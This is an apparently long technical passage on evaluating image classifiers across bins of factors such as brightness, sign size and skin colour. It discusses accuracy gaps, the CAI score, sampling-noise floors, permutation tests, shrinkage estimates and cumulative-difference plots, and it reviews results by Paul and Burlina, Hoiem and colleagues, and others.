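The choice between the two measures can reverse a result. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment, a method that trains on automatically altered copies of the images, improved MacroStd from 2.24 to 2.11 points but worsened the ordinary weighted standard deviation from 3.45 to 3.54. Such small changes may be due to chance, which alone would give a MacroStd of about 1.8 for a classifier that is 95% accurate on groups of this size.

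Chiu and colleagues prefer MacroStd because it correlates more strongly with overall accuracy (−0.89 compared with −0.78 on CIFAR-10). That is a weak argument, because a measure that correlated perfectly with accuracy would add no information. A better reason to use MacroStd is that it keeps the classes separate.

### Sensitivity and impact

Hoiem and colleagues summarised their object detectors with a pair of numbers. Sensitivity is the best subset's score minus the worst subset's, which for accuracy is simply the accuracy gap. Impact is the best subset's score minus the overall score. If the bins together contain all $n$ test images, impact can also be written as an average:

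$$\mathrm{Impact} = \max_j \mathrm{Acc}_j - \mathrm{Acc} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\max_j \mathrm{Acc}_j - \mathrm{Acc}_k\right).$$

Each term in brackets is the amount by which a bin falls short of the best one. Sensitivity is the largest of these shortfalls, and impact is their average over all images. A rare bad bin therefore produces high sensitivity and low impact:

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
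|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| Minimum accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy gap, or sensitivity | 46 points | 6 points |
| Weighted standard deviation | 6.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Impact | 1.5 points | 3.6 points |

If each classifier did as well in every bin as in its best one, A would label 15 more of the 1,000 signs correctly and B would label 36 more. A developer who wants the largest rise in overall accuracy would therefore gain more by evening out B's performance, while one who worries about a car misreading signs at dusk should work on A.

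Hoiem and colleagues found the same pattern as in A for objects partly hidden behind others, which were uncommon but often missed by detectors. They worried that researchers would abandon a method that solved this problem because it would barely raise the overall score, so they recommended testing the method on the hidden objects separately.

Impact has two limitations. It is calculated as if every bin could reach the best bin's accuracy, which is unrealistic if some images contain too little detail. It also depends on how common each condition is in the test set. If 30% of the signs were very dark instead of 2%, A's impact would be about 14 points, but its sensitivity would still be 46.

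### How Paul and Burlina used the measures

Paul and Burlina used the accuracy gap to look for nuisance factors that nobody had listed in advance, and then tried to make classifiers less sensitive to them. They tested this on classifying German traffic signs (45,322 images for training and validation) and on judging the age of celebrities in CelebA, a collection of face photographs (162,121 images for training and 39,201 for testing).

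They trained their generative model, InfoStyleGAN, on each collection, with ten latent variables representing the unknown factors. A second network had to infer each variable's value from the generated image, so the generator had to give every variable a visible effect. The generator also received the correct class as an input, which let the variables change an image's appearance independently of its class.

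Their baseline classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, which had already learned from the large ImageNet collection. They measured its accuracy in ten bins of each latent variable, then retrained it in three ways for each variable:

- **Data augmentation** added generated images to the training data, with the chosen variable spread evenly over its range.
- **Adversarial alignment** set a second network to guess the variable's value from the classifier's internal representation of an image, and trained the classifier to make that guess fail.
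- **Semantic consistency** generated the same image with two values of the variable and penalised the classifier if its output probabilities differed.

Three of the ten variables mattered for traffic signs. The baseline's accuracy gap was 22.93 points for a variable that seemed to control sign size, and 18.46 and 13.47 points for two that seemed to control lighting. The other seven gaps ranged from 0.71 to 1.34 points. For faces, the largest gaps were 8.77 points for apparent lighting and 7.20 for apparent skin colour, and the rest ranged from 1.06 to 3.62.

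Paul and Burlina also binned the real test images by measured sign area, brightness and skin colour, to see whether the retrained classifiers had become steadier on the actual factors. The accuracy gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Factor | Images | Baseline | Augmentation | Adversarial | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign size | Generated | 22.93 | 4.12 | 10.84 | 34.85 |
| Sign size | Real | 3.33 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.56 |
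| Sign lighting | Generated | 18.46 | 2.81 | 4.45 | 15.65 |
| Sign lighting | Real | 2.10 | 3.32 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Face lighting | Generated | 8.77 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 7.86 |
| Face lighting | Real | 6.07 | 6.86 | 10.41 | 4.64 |
| Skin colour | Generated | 7.20 | 1.05 | 3.99 | 2.12 |
| Skin colour | Real | 5.27 | 5.32 | 2.86 | 3.96 |

Retraining narrowed the gap in 11 of the 12 comparisons on generated images, but in only 5 on real images. Augmentation looks excellent on generated images, but on real ones it narrowed only the gap for sign size, by half a point. Some of the differences on real images are so small that they may be noise. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a classifier whose accuracy has become steady across a generated "lighting" variable will also be steady under real lighting.

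Paul and Burlina then used images with known factor values to choose the best combination of variable and retraining method. For real sign area, augmentation along variable 4 worked best. It cut the gap from 3.33 to 1.42 points and raised overall accuracy from 98.49% to 99.12%. But variable 4 had hardly affected the baseline, with a gap of 0.87 points, and it wasn't the variable that resembled size. The extra training images may have helped generally, or the best of the 30 combinations may have come out ahead by chance.

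The overall accuracies and the gaps for generated images come from different tests. An overall accuracy is a weighted average of the per-bin accuracies, so it can't be higher than all of them. But the baseline's overall accuracy on traffic signs was 98.49%, while its accuracy in the best sign-size bin on generated images was 88.73% (the minimum of 65.80% plus the gap of 22.93 points).

Paul and Burlina's description of their experiments indicates that they measured overall accuracy on the real test set. In 19 of the 20 rows they report for real factors, the overall accuracy lies between the lowest and highest bin accuracies, as it should. The exception is augmentation for face lighting, where the lowest bin accuracy is 79.93% but the overall accuracy is 79.45%, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

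If all ten sets of bins divide the same generated signs, the baseline's average accuracy on those signs must fall within the range of bin accuracies in every set, which places it between 82.1% and 82.8%. The classifier therefore did about 16 points worse on generated signs than on real ones, and some of its apparent sensitivity to size may reflect how well the generator draws signs of different sizes.

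For faces, augmentation reversed the relation. After training on images from the same generator, the classifier scored at least 86.34% in every lighting bin of the generated faces but only 79.45% on real faces. A developer who compared only the gaps on generated images would miss the drop of about two points in accuracy on real faces.

One of the minimum accuracies is also uncertain. For augmentation on sign size, the published paper gives a minimum of 79.31% on generated images, but the appendix of Paul and Burlina's preprint gives 94.29%. Both give the same gap of 4.12 points. Adversarial alignment had a minimum of 86.09%, so it has a better worst case than augmentation only if the published figure is right. The preprint's figure is more likely to be correct because it is closer to the minimums for the other nine variables, which are all above 95%.

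The real factors also show why gaps are hard to compare between tasks with different accuracies. The baseline's gap was smaller for sign area (3.33 points) than for face lighting (6.07 points), but its relative rise in errors was larger. Its error rate for signs was almost nine times as high in the worst bin as in the best (3.76% against 0.43%), while for faces it was 1.4 times as high (21.80% against 15.73%). When nearly all answers are right, even a large relative rise in errors makes a small gap, so a tester should also look at the ratio of error rates.

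### Combining the gap and accuracy in one score

Retraining can narrow the gap while lowering overall accuracy, and a developer then has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. Paul and colleagues proposed a score for this in *TARA*, which they called conjunctive accuracy improvement (CAI). Paul and Burlina call it compound accuracy improvement and write it as

$$\mathrm{CAI}_\lambda = \lambda\,(\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{base}} - \mathrm{Gap}_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}}).$$

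A positive score means the new classifier is better than the baseline. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a point of gap reduction counts compared with a point of accuracy. Both papers report results for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.75$.

The weight can decide the verdict. When Paul and Burlina applied adversarial alignment to traffic-sign variable 9, the gap fell from 1.34 to 0.70 points and overall accuracy fell from 98.49% to 96.88%. The scores are

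$$\mathrm{CAI}_{0.5} = 0.5(0.64) + 0.5(-1.61) \approx -0.48,$$

$$\mathrm{CAI}_{0.75} = 0.75(0.64) + 0.25(-1.61) \approx +0.08.$$

Retraining made the classifier worse by the first score and slightly better by the second. The result switches between worse and better at a weight of about 0.72. It also depends on mixing image sets, because the gap was measured on generated signs and the accuracy on real ones. Accuracy in the lowest bin of generated signs rose from 81.93% to 90.79%, so if Paul and Burlina had also measured accuracy on generated signs, the score would have been clearly positive at either weight.

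Paul and colleagues chose 0.5 and 0.75 only for illustration. They think that the choice should involve ethicists and policy makers, and they leave guidance on it to future work. They also present the score as a way to assess Pareto efficiency. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one group better off and none worse off. But two results in their own tables show the score contradicting this standard. (The accuracies of the higher groups follow from the published minimum and gap.)

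| Change | Lower group | Higher group | Gap | CAI at 0.5 | CAI at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added, mental-health survey | 52.9% → 55.8% | 73.6% → 79.9% | 20.7 → 24.1 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| TARA without filtering, faces by skin colour | 67.5% → 63.5% | 81.4% → 75.7% | 13.9 → 12.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 |

The noise improved accuracy for both men and women but has a negative score at a weight of 0.75. The second change, which combined generated training images with adversarial training, reduced accuracy for both skin-colour groups but has a positive score at the same weight.

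The formula explains these results. Suppose that there are $K$ bins of equal size, that the lowest bin's accuracy changes by $\Delta_{\min}$ and the highest bin's by $\Delta_{\max}$, and that they remain the lowest and highest. If the other bins stay the same, then

$$\mathrm{CAI}_\lambda = \left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}\right)\Delta_{\min} + \left(\frac{1-\lambda}{K} - \lambda\right)\Delta_{\max}.$$

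The second coefficient is negative whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $1/(K+1)$, which is one third for two groups and one eleventh for ten bins. Both weights used in the papers exceed this threshold, so a classifier's score falls when its accuracy on its best bin improves. With two groups and a weight of 0.5, a change that lowered accuracy by 1 point in the lower group and 4 points in the higher group would raise the score by 0.25 points.

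### Why a gap needs accuracy beside it

A bad classifier can easily have a small accuracy gap between bins. One that guessed at random among the 43 kinds of traffic sign would be right about 2.3% of the time in every bin, so its expected gap would be zero.

Retraining in the study by Paul and Burlina sometimes came close to this. Adversarial alignment on face variable 7 reduced the gap from 3.59 to 1.56 points, but overall accuracy fell from 81.34% to 50.03%, about chance for the two classes "young" and "old". CAI does detect this failure, with a score of about −14.6 at a weight of 0.5 and a positive score only at weights above 0.94.

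On traffic signs, the same method applied to variable 2 produced a classifier that labelled only 21.43% of real signs correctly. Its per-bin accuracy on generated signs ranged from 12.71% to 13.76%, a gap of 1.05 points. The baseline had larger gaps on six of the ten variables, so a table of gaps alone would make this classifier look good despite its low accuracy.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice because researchers usually take lower overall accuracy and a smaller gap between groups as evidence that the better-off group lost some accuracy and the worse-off group gained some. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained face classifiers on CelebA with a penalty for differences between men and women in the true positive rate, the share of positive examples that a classifier identifies. Strengthening the penalty shrank the difference but also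 lowered accuracy for every group, including the one that had been worst off.

They attribute the problem to the fact that large networks can label almost all their training images correctly, which leaves little difference between groups for the penalty to correct there. The differences appear on new images, where the network makes most of its mistakes. A training method can still shrink these differences by making the network less accurate overall, for example by disrupting its learning with noise.

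Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that methods which enforce equality between groups while otherwise maximising accuracy often level down, although they don't have to. A developer who closed an accuracy gap between brightness bins by levelling down would not make drivers any safer in the dark.

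Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst group, which can't improve unless that group does better. For a binned test, that means reporting the minimum accuracy, the overall accuracy and the gap, all measured on the same images. With two groups of equal size, you can work out both groups' accuracies from the gap and the overall accuracy, but with ten bins, only the full list of per-bin accuracies, before and after retraining, shows which bins improved and which got worse.

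## How much of a gap is sampling noise, and can bins be avoided?

The accuracy gap is the highest bin accuracy minus the lowest, so it can't be negative and is zero only when all the bins have the same accuracy. That almost never happens on a real test set, even if the classifier reads dark and bright signs equally well, because some bins score slightly above the true accuracy by chance and others slightly below. The gap is therefore positive on average even when the factor has no effect.

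### The noise floor

If the classifier's true accuracy in a bin is $p$ and the bin holds $n$ independent images, the standard error of the per-bin accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 90% accuracy and 200 images, this is 2.1 percentage points. When $K$ bins have the same size and the same true accuracy, the noise floor is approximately

$$\text{noise floor} \approx d_K \times \mathrm{SE},$$

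where $d_K$ is the average distance between the largest and smallest of $K$ random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 2.33 for five draws, 3.08 for ten and 3.74 for twenty.

For the five brightness bins, sampling noise alone would produce an average gap of 2.33 × 2.1, or about 4.9 points, and would exceed 8.2 points only one time in twenty. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 10-point gap.

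This calculation depends heavily on the images being independent. If each bin instead held 10 photographs of each of 20 physical signs, and the classifier's answers on photographs of the same sign had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the per-bin accuracy would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The noise floor would rise to about 9.5 points, so a gap of 10 points would be unremarkable.

Paul and Burlina don't give noise floors for their traffic-sign study, but their figures allow a rough estimate. With about 10,112 generated images in each of ten bins and a baseline accuracy of about 82%, the standard error is 0.38 points and the noise floor is about 1.2 points. This assumes the images are independent, which is reasonable for images drawn separately from a generator.

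The three largest gaps, all over 13 points, are far above this noise floor. The other seven range from 0.71 to 1.34 points and average 1.0, about what noise alone would produce. They are not evidence that the classifier is sensitive to those seven factors, but they don't rule out very small effects.

Paul and Burlina report that training on extra generated images reduced the gaps for these seven factors to between 0.23 and 0.63 points, with an average of 0.48. But the training also raised accuracy on generated images to roughly 97%, which lowers the noise floor to about 0.5 points. We would therefore expect the gaps to shrink to about this size even if neither classifier was sensitive to these factors.

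For their face classifier, however, all ten gaps exceed the noise floor, which is about 0.7 points with about 39,200 generated faces per bin and an accuracy near 74%. The smallest gap, 1.06 points, is only slightly larger than the gap that chance would exceed one time in twenty.

### More bins and more factors

Finer bins show more detail but are noisier. If a tester divides $N$ images into $K$ equal bins, the noise floor is about $d_K\sqrt{K\,p(1-p)/N}$, so it rises both because each accuracy is less certain and because there are more accuracies to stray. For 1,000 images and a classifier that is 90% accurate at every brightness, the approximate values in percentage points are:

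| Bins | Images per bin | Standard error | Noise floor | Gap that chance exceeds one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 21.3 |

A 10-point gap is therefore strong evidence with five bins and almost no evidence with ten. The gap expected from sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so reducing it to 1 point with five bins would take about 4,900 images per bin.

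*Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) uses a simulation to compare a group of 5,000 cases with the population it came from. The group had better outcomes except over one narrow range of the variable used to sort the cases. Ten bins blurred this exception. Fifty equal-count bins showed it, but they also produced random ups and downs that were hard to tell from real changes.

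Other measures of spread have the same upward bias as the gap. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six measures, including the gap, the ratio of the highest accuracy to the lowest, and the variance. In simulations of 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six overestimated the true differences on average. The bias grew with the number of groups, so a model could seem more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages. Similarly, a tester who uses twenty bins for brightness and five for size could wrongly conclude that a classifier is less invariant to brightness.

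Testing many factors and reporting the worst adds a further bias. If a tester tries 20 unrelated factors that have no effect, each with five bins of 200 images, the expected largest gap is almost 9 points, although the average gap is 4.9. The chance that at least one gap exceeds 8.2 points is about 64%.

Medical researchers face this problem when they search for patients who respond unusually to a treatment. In the simulations of *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), the uncorrected estimate of the effect in the selected group was 10% to 110% too large. A lower bound that should have held 95% of the time held only 14% to 89% of the time. The remaining patients seemed better off than they were because the search had removed the cases that looked worst. For a binned accuracy test, the simplest protection is to choose the worst factor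 on one set of images and measure its gap on another.

### Intervals for each bin

A confidence interval shows how uncertain each accuracy is. The usual interval, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down in small, easy bins. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 images right, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$, its limits are

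$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. In the brightness example, it runs from 78.3% to 88.4% for the darkest bin and from 89.8% to 96.5% for the middle one.

Each of these intervals describes a single bin. About one in 20 will miss the true value by chance, as Tygert points out in *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (2021), so a tester with many bins will probably find one that looks wrong.

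*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses Wilson intervals and also tests each group against everyone outside it, with a Bonferroni correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. In the brightness example, the classifier gets 84% of the darkest images right and 91.5% of the other 800. The p-value is 0.0016, or 0.008 after correction for five bins. No other bin differs significantly from the rest after correction, so the evidence points to a weakness on dark images in particular.

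A result that isn't significant may only mean that there were too few images. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company study of software that decides whether a health insurer should approve a treatment, addresses this with a power calculation. It concludes that there is no meaningful disparity only if the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting one, and otherwise treats the result as inconclusive. With two bins of 200 images and an accuracy near 90%, the chance of detecting a true 5-point difference is only about 38%. Reaching 80% would take about 565 images per bin.

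### Resampling and shuffling

A tester might use the bootstrap to get an interval for the gap itself. She draws 200 images at random from each bin, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap. She does this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

This works poorly for the gap between the highest and lowest accuracies. Chance has already spread the observed accuracies apart, and resampling adds more noise. If brightness had no effect in the five-bin example, the observed gap would average 4.9 points and the resampled gaps about 7.0. The interval would also almost never include the correct value of zero, because that requires all five resampled accuracies to tie.

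A permutation test asks instead how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one:

1. Mark each of the 1,000 images as right or wrong.
2. Shuffle the marks among the images, leaving the bins as they are.
3. Calculate the accuracy gap again.
4. Repeat the shuffling several thousand times.
5. Find the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

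For the brightness example, it should be about 0.01. The average gap over the shuffles also estimates the noise floor, even when the bins have different sizes and the simple formula fails. This is useful for equal-width bins. At 92% accuracy, a bin of 10 images has a standard error of almost 9 points and a bin of 700 only about 1 point, so the smallest bins produce most of the noise.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that researchers often misuse this method. Shuffling gives an exact test when the data in the two groups follow the same distribution, but researchers usually want to know only whether some measure of performance is equal. The groups can have equal performance but differ in other ways that affect the noise, and the test may then give false alarms much more often than intended.

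This problem mostly doesn't affect accuracy. Each answer is either right or wrong, so two bins with the same true accuracy have the same distribution of right and wrong answers. False negative rates and similar measures are riskier because their noise also depends on how many positive examples each group contains. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by its estimated standard error before shuffling, which makes the test approximately valid in large samples.

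The marks must still be independent. If the test set contains many photographs of each physical sign, shuffling single photographs separates related mistakes and makes the gaps expected by chance look too small. If all the photographs of each sign fall in the same bin, the tester can shuffle whole signs instead.

### Correcting the spread

Subtracting the noise floor from the observed gap removes too much when the bins really differ, because noise adds most to the gap when all the bins are equally likely to come out highest or lowest. If the true accuracies in the brightness example were exactly 84, 91, 94, 93 and 88%, the gap would average about 10.9 points across repeated tests. Noise would then add only about 0.9 points to the true gap of 10, much less than the noise floor of 4.9.

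The variance is easier to correct. Lum and colleagues show that, on average, the variance of the observed accuracies equals the variance of the true accuracies plus the mean squared standard error. They therefore estimate the true variance by subtraction:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k(\mathrm{Acc}_k-\overline{\mathrm{Acc}})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{SE}_k^2,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Acc}}$ is the plain average of the per-bin accuracies. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. In the brightness example, the first term is 16.5 and the second 4.4, in squared percentage points. The corrected variance is 12.1, so the standard deviation falls from 4.1 points to 3.5. Noise accounts for about a quarter of the observed variance.

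A bootstrap interval for this estimate needs a second correction. Each resampled accuracy has almost twice the original sampling variance, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much. They tested this with 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
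| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups had the same accuracy, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value, so a tester relying on them would have found a difference every time.

The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and divided age into eight ten-year bands. The largest band held 27% of the test set and the smallest 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate varied with age, but the intervals with the double correction included zero and so no longer supported that conclusion.

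### Pooling information across bins

A small bin's accuracy is uncertain partly because the usual calculation ignores all the other bins. Shrinkage methods move each estimate towards a common average, and they move the least certain estimates furthest. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_k = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}_k^2}\,(\mathrm{Acc}_k-m),$$

where $m$ is the common average and $\tau^2$ is the estimated variance of the true accuracies. In the brightness example, the estimates keep about 73% of each bin's distance from the average. The darkest bin moves from 84% to 85.6% and the middle bin from 94% to 92.9%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 7.3. That is probably too small. Shrinkage makes the individual accuracies more reliable, but it leaves them with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, less than the corrected estimate of 3.5.

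Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, pool information through regression. This is most useful when a tester divides images by several properties at once, such as brightness, size and type of sign. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate the accuracy of each combination separately.
2. Describe each combination by its individual properties, such as "dark" and "small", and by an indicator for that exact combination.
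3. Fit a regression that gives more weight to the more certain accuracies and penalises large coefficients.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty by testing how well the regression predicts data left out of the fit.

Without a penalty, the regression returns the original accuracies, and with a very strong penalty it returns the same value for every combination. With a moderate penalty, the estimate for a combination with only six images is based partly on other dark signs and other small signs.

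Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as ground truth, drew samples of 5,000, and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Regression, empirical Bayes and a related shrinkage method were all much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

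Shrinkage reduces noise but adds some bias, which ordinary intervals don't account for. Herlihy and colleagues therefore used a method designed for penalised regression. This made the intervals up to 20% narrower, and they still contained the true value about as often as they should. An earlier paper, *Model-based metrics* (2021), models a classifier's scores and uses bootstrap intervals. In the diabetes test, these intervals were even narrower, but they failed to contain the true value too often.

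Pooling assumes that the bins have something in common, so it can hide a bin that is truly exceptional. In an earlier example, a classifier read only 10 of 20 very dark signs correctly but about 95% of all others. Empirical Bayes would raise its estimated accuracy on very dark signs from 50% to about 62%. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) predicts larger bias for medical subgroups that differ from the whole population, so it reports those subgroups' results separately.

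Later work mostly refines how much to pool. *SureMap* (2024) chooses the amount by estimating its own error from the data and allows for groups of different sizes. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) compares fitting one model per patient characteristic with fitting a single model for all of them, in trials with about 10 to 30 subgroups. For the binned test, it helps to report the original accuracies and counts beside the pooled accuracies, so that readers can see which estimates pooling changed.

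Herlihy and colleagues also use regression to test whether performance varies between groups, by checking whether including group membership improves the fit over a single common value. They found clear variation in accuracy but not in the false negative rate (p = 0.47). Because the intervals for the false negative rate were very wide, they concluded that the sample was too small to tell whether that rate varied between groups.

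### Fitting a smooth curve

Pooling still starts from bins, and it treats the darkest and brightest bins as no less alike than two neighbouring ones. Logistic regression can use each image's own brightness instead. If $P(a)$ is the probability that the classifier is right at brightness $a$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{1-P(a)} = \beta_0 + s(a),$$

where $s(a)$ is a smooth curve. The left side can take any value, which keeps the fitted accuracy between 0 and 100%. The tester marks each image as right or wrong, fits the curve, and checks whether it predicts the marks significantly better than a constant accuracy does. She can then plot the fitted accuracy with a confidence band.

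In the brightness example, the classifier does best in the middle and worse at both ends. A test for a straight-line trend, with the positions of the five bins standing in for brightness, gives a p-value of 0.14 and does not detect this pattern. Adding a squared term, which lets the curve bend once, gives a p-value of 0.0007. This is stronger evidence than the permutation test on the gap provides, because the fitted curve uses the order of the bins and has only two adjustable terms besides the constant.

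A squared term fits poorly if accuracy falls and rises several times. Splines, which join short curved pieces smoothly, can follow more complicated patterns, but the more flexible the curve, the more noise it follows. The method assumes that images are independent and that accuracy changes gradually, so it would blur a sudden drop when a camera switches to night mode. It is also unreliable at the ends of the range, where there are often few images. The gap between the highest and lowest fitted accuracy is still biased upwards, so a tester should shuffle the marks and refit the curve to find the gap's noise floor.

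### Adding up the differences

Tygert avoids both bins and smooth curves by plotting a running total. His main method compares a subpopulation with a full population, but a simpler version in his appendix compares outcomes with known probabilities of success. A tester can adapt it to brightness by using the overall accuracy as that probability:

1. Sort the $n$ images from darkest to brightest.
2. Give each image 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the overall accuracy.
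3. Add up these differences, starting with the darkest image, and divide by $n$.
4. Plot the running total against the share of images included so far.

If $r_j$ is the mark of the $j$-th darkest image, the running total after $k$ images is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j-\mathrm{Acc}), \qquad C_0=0.$$

The slope over any range equals the accuracy in that range minus the overall accuracy. In the example, the total falls to −0.012 over the darkest fifth of the images, so the slope there is −0.012 / 0.2 = −0.06. This matches the 84% accuracy in that fifth minus the 90% overall accuracy. Where the plot is flat, accuracy equals the overall accuracy, regardless of the plot's height.

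The Kuiper statistic is the plot's highest value minus its lowest, including the starting point of zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the plot's largest distance from zero. To judge whether either is larger than chance would produce, the tester divides it by the noise scale, $\sigma=\sqrt{\mathrm{Acc}(1-\mathrm{Acc})/n}$.

In this version the total always returns to zero at the end, because the overall accuracy is computed from the same images. If brightness has no effect, the Kuiper statistic averages about 1.25σ and exceeds 1.75σ one time in twenty. In the example, the total reaches −0.012 after the first bin and 0.004 after the fourth, so the statistic is at least 0.016, or 1.7σ. It could be larger, since the total may reach more extreme values between the bin edges. This evidence is borderline. The squared curve gives stronger evidence because it happens to suit a single rise and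 fall.

In his main method, Tygert replaces the overall accuracy with the average result for members of the full population with nearly the same score. In one example, he sorted ImageNet's 1,300 photographs of night snakes by the confidence of ResNet18, a standard network, and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on all photographs at similar confidence. The Kuiper statistic was 0.1365, or 11.35σ, which means the running total moved by the equivalent of about 177 photographs, far more than chance would explain. Conventional bins either missed the largest differences, at one end of the confidence range, or were too noisy elsewhere.

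Tygert's second method compares two groups, such as signs photographed in rain and in dry weather, at similar brightness. It sorts all the images by brightness and splits the sorted list into runs of consecutive images from the same group. It then averages the results in each run, compares neighbouring runs, and adds up the differences. Tygert tested it on two simulated groups with no true difference, and the Kuiper statistic was 1.15σ, within the range of ordinary noise. He prefers comparing a group with the full population where possible, because the two-group method compares images that differ slightly in brightness.

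Both methods assume independent outcomes and need a distinct score for every image, so a tester must break ties at random. They can also miss differences that repeatedly change direction. In one simulation with 3,300 cases, a group's results swung well above and below those of the population, but the swings largely cancelled in the running total. The Kuiper statistic was only 2.2σ and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic 1.4σ, although the plot showed the swings. A tester who suspects such a pattern should look at the plot as well as the statistic.

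## What have binned tests found about size, brightness and other factors?

In most binned tests on photographs, scores have varied widely with object size but only slightly with brightness. Many of these tests used object detectors, whose scores are not strictly accuracies. The studies from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

### Size and occlusion in the PASCAL photographs

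Hoiem and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 Flickr photographs with boxes around objects from 20 categories. For seven categories (aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, cat, chair and dining table), one of the researchers labelled how much of each object was hidden, which parts were visible and which sides faced the camera. They tested the Vedaldi detector and two versions (v2 and the later v4) of the Felzenszwalb detector, which models an object as a set of movable parts.

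Researchers usually score detectors by average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to every box it draws. At a given confidence threshold, recall $R$ is the share of objects it finds and precision $P$ is the share of its boxes that are right. Average precision is the average of $P$ as the threshold falls and the detector finds more objects. If there are $N_j$ objects to find and the detector raises $F$ false alarms, then

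$$P = \frac{R\,N_j}{R\,N_j + F}.$$

Precision therefore depends on the number of objects as well as on how well the detector works. Suppose a detector finds half of the 28 smallest aeroplanes and half of the 114 medium ones, with 50 false alarms for each group. Its precision is 14/64, or 22%, on the small ones and 57/107, or 53%, on the medium ones, although it handles both equally well.

Hoiem and colleagues corrected for this by replacing $N_j$ with the same constant, about 743, for every group of objects. The normalised precision is 88% for both groups in the example. The correction can reverse a ranking. The v4 detector's average precision was 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows, but the test set held 4,528 people and 244 cows. After normalisation, the scores were 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

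Averaging the normalised scores of the seven categories gives the following results by size:

| Size within the category | Share of objects | Vedaldi | Felzenszwalb v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small | 10% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Small | 20% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Large | 20% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Extra-large | 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both detectors did best on large objects and worse on extra-large ones, the same pattern as for the aeroplanes discussed earlier. The v4 detector's score on boats, for example, fell from 0.43 for large ones to 0.14 for extra-large ones. The pattern doesn't hold for every category, since the same detector scored highest on extra-large cats.

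Hoiem and colleagues averaged the worst groups' scores across categories, and did the same for the best groups. For v4, the worst and best size groups averaged 0.060 and 0.445, compared with 0.277 overall. (Averaging the separate category scores gives about 0.03 for the worst groups, so 0.060 may be slightly too high.) Aspect ratio, an object's width divided by its height, had the next largest gap, with averages of 0.121 and 0.435. For occlusion, where something else partly hides the object, the averages were 0.103 and 0.323.

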